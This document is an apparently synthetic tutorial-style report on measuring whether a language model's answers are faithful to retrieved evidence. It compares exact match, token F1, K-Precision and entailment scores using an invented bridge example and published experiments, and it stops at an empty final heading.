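# Measuring whether a language model's answer is faithful to its evidence with exact match, token F1 and entailment scores

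## What is compared with what: question, passage, reference answer and model answer

Language models often answer questions from a text they are given. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds a few passages relevant to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. This gives the model newer information than its training did, and it gives the reader something to check the answer against. Models still add material that isn't in the passages or misstate what the passages say. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 5,934 answers that six models from 2023 wrote from web passages, and they marked at least one such error in 29.1% of the answers. They found errors in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers and in 510 of the 989 from the smallest Llama 2 model.

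Reading answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often compute scores instead. Exact match (EM) and token F1 both compare the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer written beforehand. An entailment score comes from a second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The three scores measure different things, although they can look alike side by side in a results table, because they do not all compare the same texts.

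### The four texts

The question is whatever the user wants to know. The evidence passage is the text that the model receives and from which its answer ought to follow. The reference answer is the answer that the makers of a test set recorded as right; the model never receives it. The model answer is what the model then writes. A small invented case shows all four:

> Passage: "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932. It was designed by Ingrid Moe and replaced a ferry that had run since 1871."
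>
> Question: when was the Halden Bridge opened?
>
> Reference answer: 1932

Suppose that five models reply as follows:

- (a) "1932"
- (b) "The bridge was opened in 1932."
- (c) "1871"
- (d) "It was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII."
- (e) "It was not opened in 1932."

Reference answers are often as short as the one here. In the three test sets used in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), they average 2.16, 2.46 and 10.98 words, because annotators produce short answers more easily and consistently.

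A reference answer may be wrong, or may include information that the passage does not support. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used test set. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined news summaries, using a journalist's own summary as the reference. It found that 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained something that the article did not support, though the journalists presumably knew it to be true.

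### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful when everything it asserts is in the evidence passage or follows from it, and correct when it is true and gives what the question asks for, whatever the passage contains. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes much the same distinction, between consistency with the source and agreement with world knowledge. It also notes that some researchers take the source as the "fact", in which case the two notions are the same.

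An answer can be correct but unfaithful to its passage, or faithful but incorrect. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is correct about the world but unfaithful, while "on Mars" is faithful but incorrect. Similar cases occur in ordinary use. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* reports that GPT-3.5, asked where the band One Direction is from, named London and then added Mullingar, which is true but absent from the passage. The same paper gives an example of an answer that is neither correct nor faithful. Asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, Flan-T5 answered "1835", although the passage explained that pencils never contained lead.

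An answer can also be faithful and true but still incorrect, because it answers a different question. If the question asks for a date, "It was designed by Ingrid Moe" is incorrect, even though it follows word for word from the bridge passage.

Sorting the five bridge answers requires a test for "follows from". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting "According to P" before the statement, where P is the source, and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. The test requires a complete statement, but many answers are fragments, so the paper first uses the context to spell out what the answer means. If someone has just asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives only his date of birth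 and the month of release supports this, because the test allows simple reasoning about dates.

Answers (a) and (b) both amount to "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932". Both are faithful to the passage, and both are correct if the passage's date is right. If the date is a misprint and the bridge opened in 1934, both answers are still faithful but incorrect.

Answer (c) is unfaithful, although "1871" occurs in the passage. Read with the question, the answer means that the bridge opened in 1871. According to the passage, the ferry started that year and the bridge opened in 1932.

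Answer (d) gets the date from the passage and the king from somewhere else. One unsupported part is enough to make the whole answer unfaithful, a rule that Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, also adopt. Whether (d) is correct depends on a fact outside the passage. If the king did open the bridge, the answer is correct and unfaithful; if he did not, it is neither. (Some evaluators are more lenient and judge correctness only on the part that replies to the question, in which case the date alone would carry it.)

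Answer (e) denies what the passage asserts, so it is unfaithful. It also fails to supply a date.

### What the model actually used

Some researchers use "faithful" differently, to mean that the model actually drew on the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. They use "post-rationalisation" for cases where, for example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" based on its training data and then cites a document that happens to agree.

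Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by copying four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited. They then asked the question again. With questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 52 of 371 statements, or 14.0%. With the RAGTruth questions, the figure was 2.9%. In one case, a model that had cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker switched to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The experiment shows that a citation can follow a few matching words, but not which passage, if any, produced the original answer.

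Exact match, token F1 and entailment scores compare finished texts, so they cannot show whether the model took its answer from the passage or recalled it from training. In this report, a recalled answer still counts as faithful if it follows from the passage.

### Contradicted and unsupported content

Answers (c), (d) and (e) are all unfaithful. The passage contradicts (c) and (e), but it neither supports nor rules out the royal opening in (d). Niu and colleagues call the first kind of error "conflict" and the second "baseless information". In their example of conflict, the passage gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for good ultrasound pictures and weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones, but the answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 for the best.

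"Contradicted" and "unsupported" are plainer than the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, which papers now define in different ways. Maynez and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic when a summary misrepresents material from the document, and extrinsic when it adds material from outside. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for whatever conflicts with the input or lacks support in it, and "extrinsic" for hallucinations defined in relation to the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows the newer usage. King Haakon is therefore an extrinsic hallucination by the 2020 definitions and an intrinsic one by those used in the 2026 paper.

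In question answering, unsupported content is far more common than contradictions. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, counted the characters in the RAGTruth spans that annotators had marked as unfaithful. In the question-answering part, 28,986 characters were in unsupported content and 2,349 in contradictions. In news summaries, contradictions made up about a third of the marked characters.

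Contradictions are rare but can be hard to catch. Yamada and Arase built a detector that masks each word of an answer and tries to recover it from the passage. A word that it cannot recover with confidence counts as unfaithful. On the question-answering data, the detector caught around nine tenths of the unsupported content but only 14.0% of the contradictions. They attribute the missed contradictions to closely related wording in the passage, which a contradiction nearly always has. In answer (e), for example, every word except "not" occurs in the bridge passage.

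Content that the passage doesn't support may still be true, so evaluators have to decide whether to count it as an error. Findings on how often it is true differ widely. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries to be wrong, while Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of the unsupported entities in summaries (such as names and places) were factual. The two figures count different things, and both describe older summarisation models. Niu and colleagues mark such details as hallucinations even when they may be true, because models often get details wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. They add a separate label for readers who prefer to accept these cases. Judging support first seems sensible, because the passage is enough to show whether a detail is supported but usually not whether it is true.

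### Premise and hypothesis

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing people a photo caption and asking them to write one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions give the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). An NLI model trained on such pairs gives each label a probability, and the probability of entailment is the entailment score.

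With the bridge passage as premise, (b) should be labelled as entailed, (d) as neutral and (e) as contradicted. These labels correspond closely, but not perfectly, to faithful, unsupported and contradicted answers. Annotation guidelines reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) require the whole hypothesis to follow from the premise, but the premise need not follow from the hypothesis. The passage therefore entails (b) even though (b) does not entail the passage. The guidelines also accept inferences that are only very probable, and they allow common knowledge, such as that the president of a country is a citizen of it. This is looser than entailment in logic, and a strict reader of a contract or a medical leaflet might want less leeway.

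Bowman and colleagues point out that "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. There is no such doubt in the bridge example because the question specifies the subject.

### Which pair each measure uses

The table also includes three scores related to the main ones. Token recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model answer. Containment match checks whether the model answer contains the reference answer as an unbroken string. K-Precision is the share of the model answer's words that appear in the evidence passage.

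| Measure | Compares the model answer with | Leaves out | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, token F1 | reference answer | evidence passage | correctness |
| Token recall, containment match | reference answer | evidence passage | correctness |
| K-Precision | evidence passage | reference answer | faithfulness |
| Entailment score, passage as premise | evidence passage | reference answer | faithfulness |

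Word-based scores such as exact match and token F1 don't use the question, and an entailment check uses it only if the evaluator includes it in the hypothesis. Human raters of faithfulness do read the question. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three raters first saw a question with its answer and judged whether the answer was interpretable. They then saw the passage and judged whether it supported the answer. The procedure did not use the reference answer.

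Evaluators use the measures together because EM and token F1 compare the model's answer only with the reference answer, while entailment scores compare it only with the passage. If an evaluator replaces the bridge passage with one about another bridge, the answer "1932" loses its support, but its EM and token F1 do not change. Maynez and colleagues warn that an entailment measure used alone is easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence, and they recommend pairing it with a measure that uses a reference. A model that replied to every question by copying a sentence from the passage would be perfectly faithful but would seldom answer the question.

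Checking the model's answer against both the passage and the reference answer can still miss an error. If the makers of a test set took the reference answer from the same passage that the model receives, a wrong date in the passage also appears in the reference, and a model answer that repeats it passes both checks.

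## Exact match and token F1 against a reference answer

Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer takes only a few lines of code. Evaluators commonly follow the rules that came with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a set of 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) briefly describes exact match and token F1, and the *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* gives the details.

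### Cleaning up the text

The script normalises both texts before comparing them. It lowercases all letters, deletes punctuation, removes the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces, in that order, so "The Halden Bridge." becomes "halden bridge". Exact match is 1 if the normalised texts are identical and 0 otherwise.

These rules are crude and sometimes cause errors. The script leaves no space where it deletes a punctuation mark, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and no longer matches "s block". Likewise, "3.5" becomes "35", so an answer of "35" counts as an exact match for a reference of "3.5". "Hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis" because the script treats the "A" as an article and deletes it. Such cases hardly matter in a test set of names and dates, but they could in one full of measurements or medical terms.

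The rules are also designed for English. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which tests how well language models recall facts, adapts them to other languages by also removing Spanish and Arabic articles and splitting Chinese and Japanese text into single characters. Token F1 in Chinese and Japanese then counts characters instead of words, so it isn't comparable with token F1 in English.

### Counting the shared words

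To compute token F1, the script splits each cleaned text at the spaces into words, or tokens. It ignores their order but keeps track of repeats: if a word occurs twice in the model's answer and once in the reference, it counts as shared once. Call the number of shared words *s*, the number of words in the model's answer *m* and the number in the reference *r*. Then:

- precision = *s* / *m*
- recall = *s* / *r*
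- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*s* / (*m* + *r*)

Recall in this formula is token recall. If the reference is "New York, New York" and the model answers "New York", they share two words, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Many test sets list several reference answers for a question. The script compares the model's answer with each of them and keeps the highest EM and the highest F1. It then averages each score over all questions and multiplies by 100, so papers report an F1 of, say, 66.3.

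People don't get full marks either. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers from other crowdworkers for each question used in testing, then scored one person's answer against the rest as if a model had written it. People scored 77.0 on EM and 86.8 on F1, so a model that answered exactly as they do would lose almost a quarter of the EM points. Most mismatches came from a phrase that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair with an F1 of 0.67.

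### Questions that the passage does not answer

The second version of SQuAD, described in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), includes 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to seem answerable from the paragraph when they aren't. For the bridge passage, one such question could be "Who designed the ferry?", with "Ingrid Moe" as the tempting wrong answer.

The script treats the reference answer to an unanswerable question as an empty string. A model that returns nothing scores 1 on both EM and F1, and a model that returns any words scores 0 on both. Almost half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always returned nothing would have an F1 of 48.9%. The best model in the 2018 paper reached 66.3%. The script also reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which are worth reading before the overall average.

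When the passage doesn't answer the question, a language model is more likely to write "The passage does not say" than to return nothing. That reply is correct but scores 0 against an empty reference answer. Evaluators therefore tell the model which phrase to use and convert that phrase to an empty answer before scoring. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) counts a reply as empty only if it is exactly the prescribed phrase. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) prescribes "unanswerable" and counts any reply containing that word as declining to answer. The reply "This is unanswerable from the passage" would therefore get full marks under the second rule but 0 under the first.

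### Scores for the five bridge answers

The reference answer to the bridge question is one word, "1932". When a model's answer has *m* words and includes a one-word reference, F1 is 2 / (*m* + 1), so the score depends only on the answer's length. After normalisation, (b) has five words, (d) has nine and (e) has six.

| Model answer | EM | Precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
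| (a) "1932" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (b) "The bridge was opened in 1932." | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (c) "1871" | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| (d) "It was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII." | 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 |
| (e) "It was not opened in 1932." | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1 |

Answers (a) and (b) give the same information, but (b)'s F1 is two thirds lower because it is a full sentence. Answer (e) negates (b) but scores almost as high. If (b) had used the bridge's full name, it would have had six words, like (e), and the same F1. No F1 threshold can therefore reliably separate a correct sentence from its negation.

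Token recall and containment match correct the score of (b) because they ignore extra words. But they also give full marks to (d) and (e), where the king and the word "not" are the extra words. A model that answered every question by copying out the entire evidence passage would get full marks whenever the passage contained the reference answer.

The two measures can differ when the reference has more than one word. If the reference is "Ingrid Moe" and the model writes "Moe, Ingrid", token recall is 1 but containment match is 0, because the words are in a different order. Containment match can also be 1 by accident, as when the reference is "7" and the answer is "1871".

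Some evaluators combine the measures. *You Only Pass Once* counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference or its token F1 is at least 0.5. Only (c) would fail that test.

### Right answers in different words

Even a short, correct answer can score low if its wording differs from the reference's. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) paired model answers to SQuAD questions with reference answers they did not exactly match. Raters saw the question, the passage and both answers. In 55% of the pairs, they judged that the model's answer could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. The models, all from 2020 or earlier, answered by copying a stretch of the passage, so their wording probably varied less than a modern language model's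 would.

Several of the correct answers that the raters' task was meant to recover have an F1 of 0: "Napoleon" where the reference is "Napoleon's", "0.5–1.4 m" for "50–140 cm", and "He never graduated from the university" for "no". A wrong answer can score much higher. When asked how two classes of computing problems are related, a model answered "P is not equal to NP" where the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP". The two statements mean different things, but F1 is above 0.8 because five of the six words match.

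How much a missing word matters depends on the question, but token F1 doesn't account for this. When the question is what types of teachers are retiring, "secondary school" is as good an answer as the reference, "secondary school teachers", and its F1 is 0.80. When the question is what is typical of the weather in Southern California, answering "rain" instead of "infrequent rain" reverses the meaning, yet the F1 is still 0.67. The first answer scores higher only because its reference is longer.

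Token F1 is also symmetrical, so swapping the reference and the model's answer leaves the score unchanged. Bulian and colleagues argue that a measure of correctness shouldn't be symmetrical, because adding relevant detail to an answer usually does no harm, while leaving it out does. They also found a similar proportion of acceptable answers at different F1 scores above zero, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean an answer is twice as good as one that scores 0.3.

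Using more reference answers per question can bring token F1 closer to human ratings. Bulian and colleagues scored the same answers from Luke, then the leading system on SQuAD, first with one reference per question and then with all of them, about three on average. F1 rose from 87.3 to 95.0, and human ratings put Luke's accuracy at 96.8%. The 7.7-point gain was much larger than Luke's lead over the runner-up, XLNet, which was less than one F1 point.

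Collecting every acceptable answer is seldom possible, however. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, took 301 questions from Natural Questions and judged the answers of twelve systems by hand, with a search engine to help. They accepted 493 answers that had failed exact match, and sorted them by the reason:

- About half meant the same as the reference in other words. This group includes aliases, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", and sentences that contained the reference word for word.
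- About a fifth answered questions with many possible answers. One question asked for strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and the reference list had only six of them.
- In 15%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference. The fiftieth star joined the American flag in "1960" or on "July 4, 1960".
- In 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. The test set gave the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the right answer is Mestizos.

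Token recall would give full credit to sentences that contain the reference, but none to a correct alias that shares no words with it. For a question about Beijing's former name, the test set accepted "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct.

One remedy is to write the references as search patterns that allow for variants. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this with an older test set that came with such patterns. The resulting scores put the systems in almost exactly the same order as human judgments did, but underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Another remedy is to train a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Bulian and colleagues trained one, BEM, on their ratings. Its judgments matched the raters' on 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 76.0% for token F1 with a threshold of 0.5.

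### An experiment with 1,200 responses

These problems are worse when language models write full sentences, and *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* measured how much worse. The study used 100 questions from each of three test sets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, where a question requires at least two passages; and TopiOCQA, where questions are part of a conversation. Four models, Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, answered all 300 questions. The passages they received always included one with the answer, so a failed search could not explain a wrong reply.

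Two annotators judged each response. They saw the question and the reference answer but not the model's name. They agreed on 92.4% of the responses, and a third annotator decided the rest. The annotators judged 961 responses correct and 239 incorrect.

| Mean score | EM | Token F1 | Token recall | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged correct | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Responses judged incorrect | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

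EM accepted a wrong response only once in 239 cases, but it rejected 78% of the correct responses. Of the 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were more elaborate than the reference answer. Another 11% answered open-ended questions such as "what was the watergate scandal?", where two good answers may have few words in common.

Each score was then compared with the human judgements across all 1,200 responses using Spearman's rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 100 a perfect one. The correlation was 27 for EM, 47 for token F1, 53 for containment match, 60 for token recall and 67 for a GPT-4 judge. For BEM, which had done so well on SQuAD answers, it was 54, lower than for token recall, which only counts matching words. BEM's training data consisted of short phrases copied from passages, which may explain the drop.

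Token recall does well in these figures for two reasons that might not hold elsewhere. Only a fifth of the responses were wrong, so there were few chances to accept a wrong one. The authors also judged only the part of a response that addressed the question. By this lenient standard, the date alone makes answer (d) correct, and a measure that ignores extra words is bound to do well. Token recall would be much too lenient for an evaluator who wants every statement in the answer to be true.

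### When the choice of score changes the ranking

If every system lost the same number of points, a strict score would still rank them correctly. In practice, systems that write longer answers lose more. The same paper compared the four models with FiD, a much smaller system. It used a different version of FiD for each test set, and training on similar questions had taught each version to write answers as short as the references. These are the results on Natural Questions, in per cent:

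| System | EM | Token F1 | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama 2 ranks last by EM and first by token recall. Its EM is below 1% because it hardly ever replied with only the reference phrase, so the score is almost no evidence of how well it answers questions. The ranking by token recall may also be wrong, because a long answer has more chances to include the reference words. The annotators' judgments can't confirm the full ranking because they did not cover FiD's answers.

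Kamalloo and colleagues ranked twelve systems by EM and by human judgement. EMDR² had the highest EM, 53.2%, while InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored only 33.9%. Human judges put InstructGPT first, with 75.8% against 73.1% for EMDR². The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23, where 1 means the same order.

Other comparisons show less disagreement. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), word matching and human judges ranked five systems differently on Natural Questions, where the judges placed GPT-4 above Bing Chat and word matching placed it below. The two rankings were identical on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. TriviaQA's references include long lists of aliases, which probably helped. *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, also found that simple word overlap ranked whole systems much as people did when the questions were about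 text. The paper's explanation is that so many of the answers were names. Word matching can therefore be good enough to compare systems on questions about names, provided that the systems write answers of similar length, but it is less reliable for judging whether a particular answer is right.

### Asking the model for a short answer

One remedy for long answers is to tell the model to be brief or show it examples of brief answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT 64 example questions with short answers before each new question, EM rose from 12.6% to 33.9%, but accuracy by human judgement rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%. Most of the improvement in EM therefore came from the change in format.

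*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, with three different instructions for writing answers. Token F1 was 18.7 with one, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with an instruction to be terse. The paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness and uses a language model judge instead. The gap was smaller on HotpotQA, where reference answers are short names and dates.

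Their worked example gives "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden". The SQuAD script would give 0.50 because it removes "the" before counting tokens, so evaluators also need to check the code.

Models differ in how briefly they answer the same prompt, which distorts comparisons between them. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 the passages from four test sets and asked them to reason before answering. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had an EM of 7.1% and Gemma 2 9B had 56.4%. With a language model judge that also accepted other wordings, they scored 84.6% and 88.7%, which reduced the gap from about 49 points to about 4.

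Ho and colleagues also had people judge 1,288 of the answers. The correlation with human judgement was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best language model judge. The correlation for EM may be too low. Llama 3.1 70B had no exact matches in the sample, although its EM was 61.0% on one of the four test sets and 34.2% on another. The sample must therefore have contained unusually many mismatches, and EM cannot correlate well with human judgement when it is 0 for nearly every answer.

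With current models, keeping answers short reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* still reports lower accuracy by EM than by a language model judge, even with aliases in the reference list, because EM rejects correct answers that have extra words. Even a short, correct answer may be missing from the list. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, the authors noticed that many models kept giving the same "wrong" answers to certain questions. These were valid synonyms they had left out. They now use a majority vote of three language model judges from different companies.

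Lists need a different approach, since a model may name the right items in another order or by other names. *ListQA* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to mark each item right or wrong, then computes precision, recall and F1 over items instead of words. *ListQA* also compares the judge's marks with human marks on 3,313 items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. For whole answers, the judge's F1 correlated at 0.965 with the human F1.

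Asking for short answers also has drawbacks. People often prefer fuller answers, so a product may use a different prompt from the one in the test. Short answers also leave out the material that is most likely to be unfaithful. A model that would give a user an unsupported detail about King Haakon may write only "1932" when told to be brief, so the detail would not show up in the test.

### An exact match without a passage

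In the original SQuAD, systems answered by selecting a span of the passage, and crowdworkers had highlighted the reference answers in the same passage. An exact match therefore meant that the answer was in the passage and, if the crowdworkers had highlighted correct answers, that the passage supported it. This followed from how the test set was built, since neither exact match nor token F1 uses the passage.

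With language models the connection is easily lost. They can answer from memory, and in RAG they receive whatever the search component finds, which may not be the text that the annotators read. In the experiment by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT received no passages, only the 64 examples to show it the format, and still matched a reference answer exactly on a third of the questions. Even a perfect EM would not have shown that its answers were faithful to a passage, because it had none.

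Some evaluators therefore score separately whether the evidence supports the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compares several hundred RAG set-ups, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers. It measures agreement with the reference using EM and token F1, and uses a language model judge to check the answer against the retrieved passages.

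## Word overlap with the evidence passage

Counting shared words can also give a rough check of an answer against its evidence. The calculation is the same as for token F1, except that the evidence passage replaces the reference answer. An evaluator needs only the passage and the model's answer, so the check works without a reference answer or a trained scoring model.

### Knowledge-F1 and K-Precision

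*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) introduced Knowledge-F1 to test whether chatbots used Wikipedia text. The test conversations were between people, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. Knowledge-F1 is the token F1 between the chatbot's reply and the text this person used at the same point in the conversation. On one set of conversations, the language model BART scored 17.7 with no text, 26.0 with text found by a search component, and 61.2 with the text the person had used. The person's own replies scored only 35.9, and only 5.21 in a second set about films. A high Knowledge-F1 therefore shows that a reply repeats much of the text, which people don't usually do in conversation.

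Knowledge-F1 suits question answering even less. Recall here is the share of the passage's words that appear in the answer, and a good answer may need only a small part of the passage. The bridge passage has 20 words after the SQuAD clean-up, and the answer "1932" contains one of them, so its recall is 0.05 and its Knowledge-F1 is 0.10. A model would have to repeat nearly the whole passage to score close to 1.

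*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* argues that the comparison should be asymmetrical, since a faithful answer can be part of the passage but not the reverse. Its metric, K-Precision, therefore drops recall and keeps only precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage.

| Model answer | Faithful | Recall over the passage | Knowledge-F1 | K-Precision |
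|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "1932" | yes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| (b) "The bridge was opened in 1932." | yes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| (c) "1871" | no | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| (d) "It was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII." | no | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| (e) "It was not opened in 1932." | no | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

Knowledge-F1 ranks (d) first because it is the longest answer and shares the most words with the passage, even though the passage never mentions a king. K-Precision gives the wrong date in (c) the same perfect score as both faithful answers, so no threshold can separate (c) from them. The denial in (e) scores higher than (d) on K-Precision because "not" is only one word that isn't in the passage, while "King Haakon VII" is three.

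### Leaving some words out

An answer often repeats words from the question, and the passage usually contains those words too. Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, found that people put more trust in systems that repeat the user's words, even when the answer is unfaithful. Their variant of Knowledge-F1, K-F1++, ignores answer words that come from the question. K-Precision++ applies the same change to K-Precision. In the bridge example, this lowers (d) from 0.67 to 0.57 and (e) from 0.83 to 0.75, while the other three stay at 1.00.

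Very common words also inflate the scores, since almost any English passage contains "was" and "in". *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations* (2024) checks generated answers against a document by removing these "stop words" and reducing the remaining words to their stems, so that "opened" matches "opening", before computing precision. Answer (d) now scores 0.40, a clearer sign of unfaithfulness. But many lists of stop words include "not", and removing it raises the score of answer (e) to 1.00.

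### An experiment with 544 responses

The paper that proposed K-Precision also reports a second experiment, separate from the one on correctness, to find out which of these scores agree with human readers. The same four models were given 50 questions from each of the same three test sets, along with the passage or passages known to contain the answer. Annotators judged whether each response was fully, partially or not at all supported by its passage. After excluding cases where they marked the passage as irrelevant to the question, 544 of the 600 responses remained.

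The annotators found 85.3% of the responses fully supported, 9% partially and 5.7% not at all. For the comparison with automatic scores, only full support counted as faithful. These are the Spearman correlations with that label:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 55 |
| K-Precision | 50 |
| K-Precision++ | 44 |
| Q², which uses generated questions and an NLI model | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 24 |
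| Precision with word embeddings (BERTScore) | 23 |
| K-F1++ | -6 |
| Knowledge-F1 | -10 |
| Recall over the passage | -14 |

K-Precision came within five points of GPT-4 and did twice as well as GPT-3.5. The negative figures for Knowledge-F1 and recall mean that responses covering more of the passage were, if anything, less often faithful. Length probably explains this, because a longer response uses more of the passage but also has more room for mistakes. Leaving out the question's words made K-Precision slightly worse, possibly because a short answer then has few words left to score, so a single harmless mismatch lowers the score a lot.

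### Why counting words worked, and when it should fail

K-Precision suits these test sets. Most of the questions ask for a name, a date or another short fact, which a model can hardly give without using the passage's own word for it. When a model adds something, it usually introduces words that aren't in the passage, as when GPT-3.5 added Mullingar to its answer about One Direction. Unsupported content is far more common than contradictions in question answering, so a score that detects new words can detect most errors.

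The result is also based on few errors, since only about 80 of the 544 responses were not fully supported. Such imbalanced labels make correlations harder to interpret. A correlation of 50 is moderate at best, as is GPT-4's 55.

K-Precision should do worse when the errors are small changes to statements in the passage. The annotators' "partially supported" group consisted largely of such cases. In one, the passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as about 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15 miles per hour". The wrong range barely lowers the response's K-Precision, because most of the surrounding words about speed and flight are in the passage.

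K-Precision should also be less reliable when a faithful answer rewords the passage. If (b) had read "Traffic first crossed the structure in 1932", only "in" and "1932" would match, and K-Precision would be 0.33, half the score of the answer with the king. This matters when comparing models that write in different styles. On Natural Questions, with the right passage supplied, Flan-T5 scored 94.0, Alpaca and Llama 2 both 69.4, and GPT-3.5 65.5. The paper concludes that Flan-T5 is by far the most faithful of the four. That may be true, but Flan-T5 also tended to reply with a bare phrase, while the others wrote sentences with connecting words that weren't in the passage, so GPT-3.5's score of 65.5 doesn't mean that a third of what it wrote was unsupported.

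Although the formula doesn't include the passage's length, a longer passage can also raise the score because it contains more of any answer's words by chance. When GPT-3.5 answered Natural Questions from eight retrieved passages instead of the right one, its K-Precision rose from 65.5 to 81.5, even though the eight included the right passage for only 37% of the questions. On HotpotQA, its score barely changed. The answers also differed, so chance matches may not explain the whole rise on Natural Questions. Still, it isn't safe to compare K-Precision scores from set-ups with different amounts of text.

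### Copying and faithfulness

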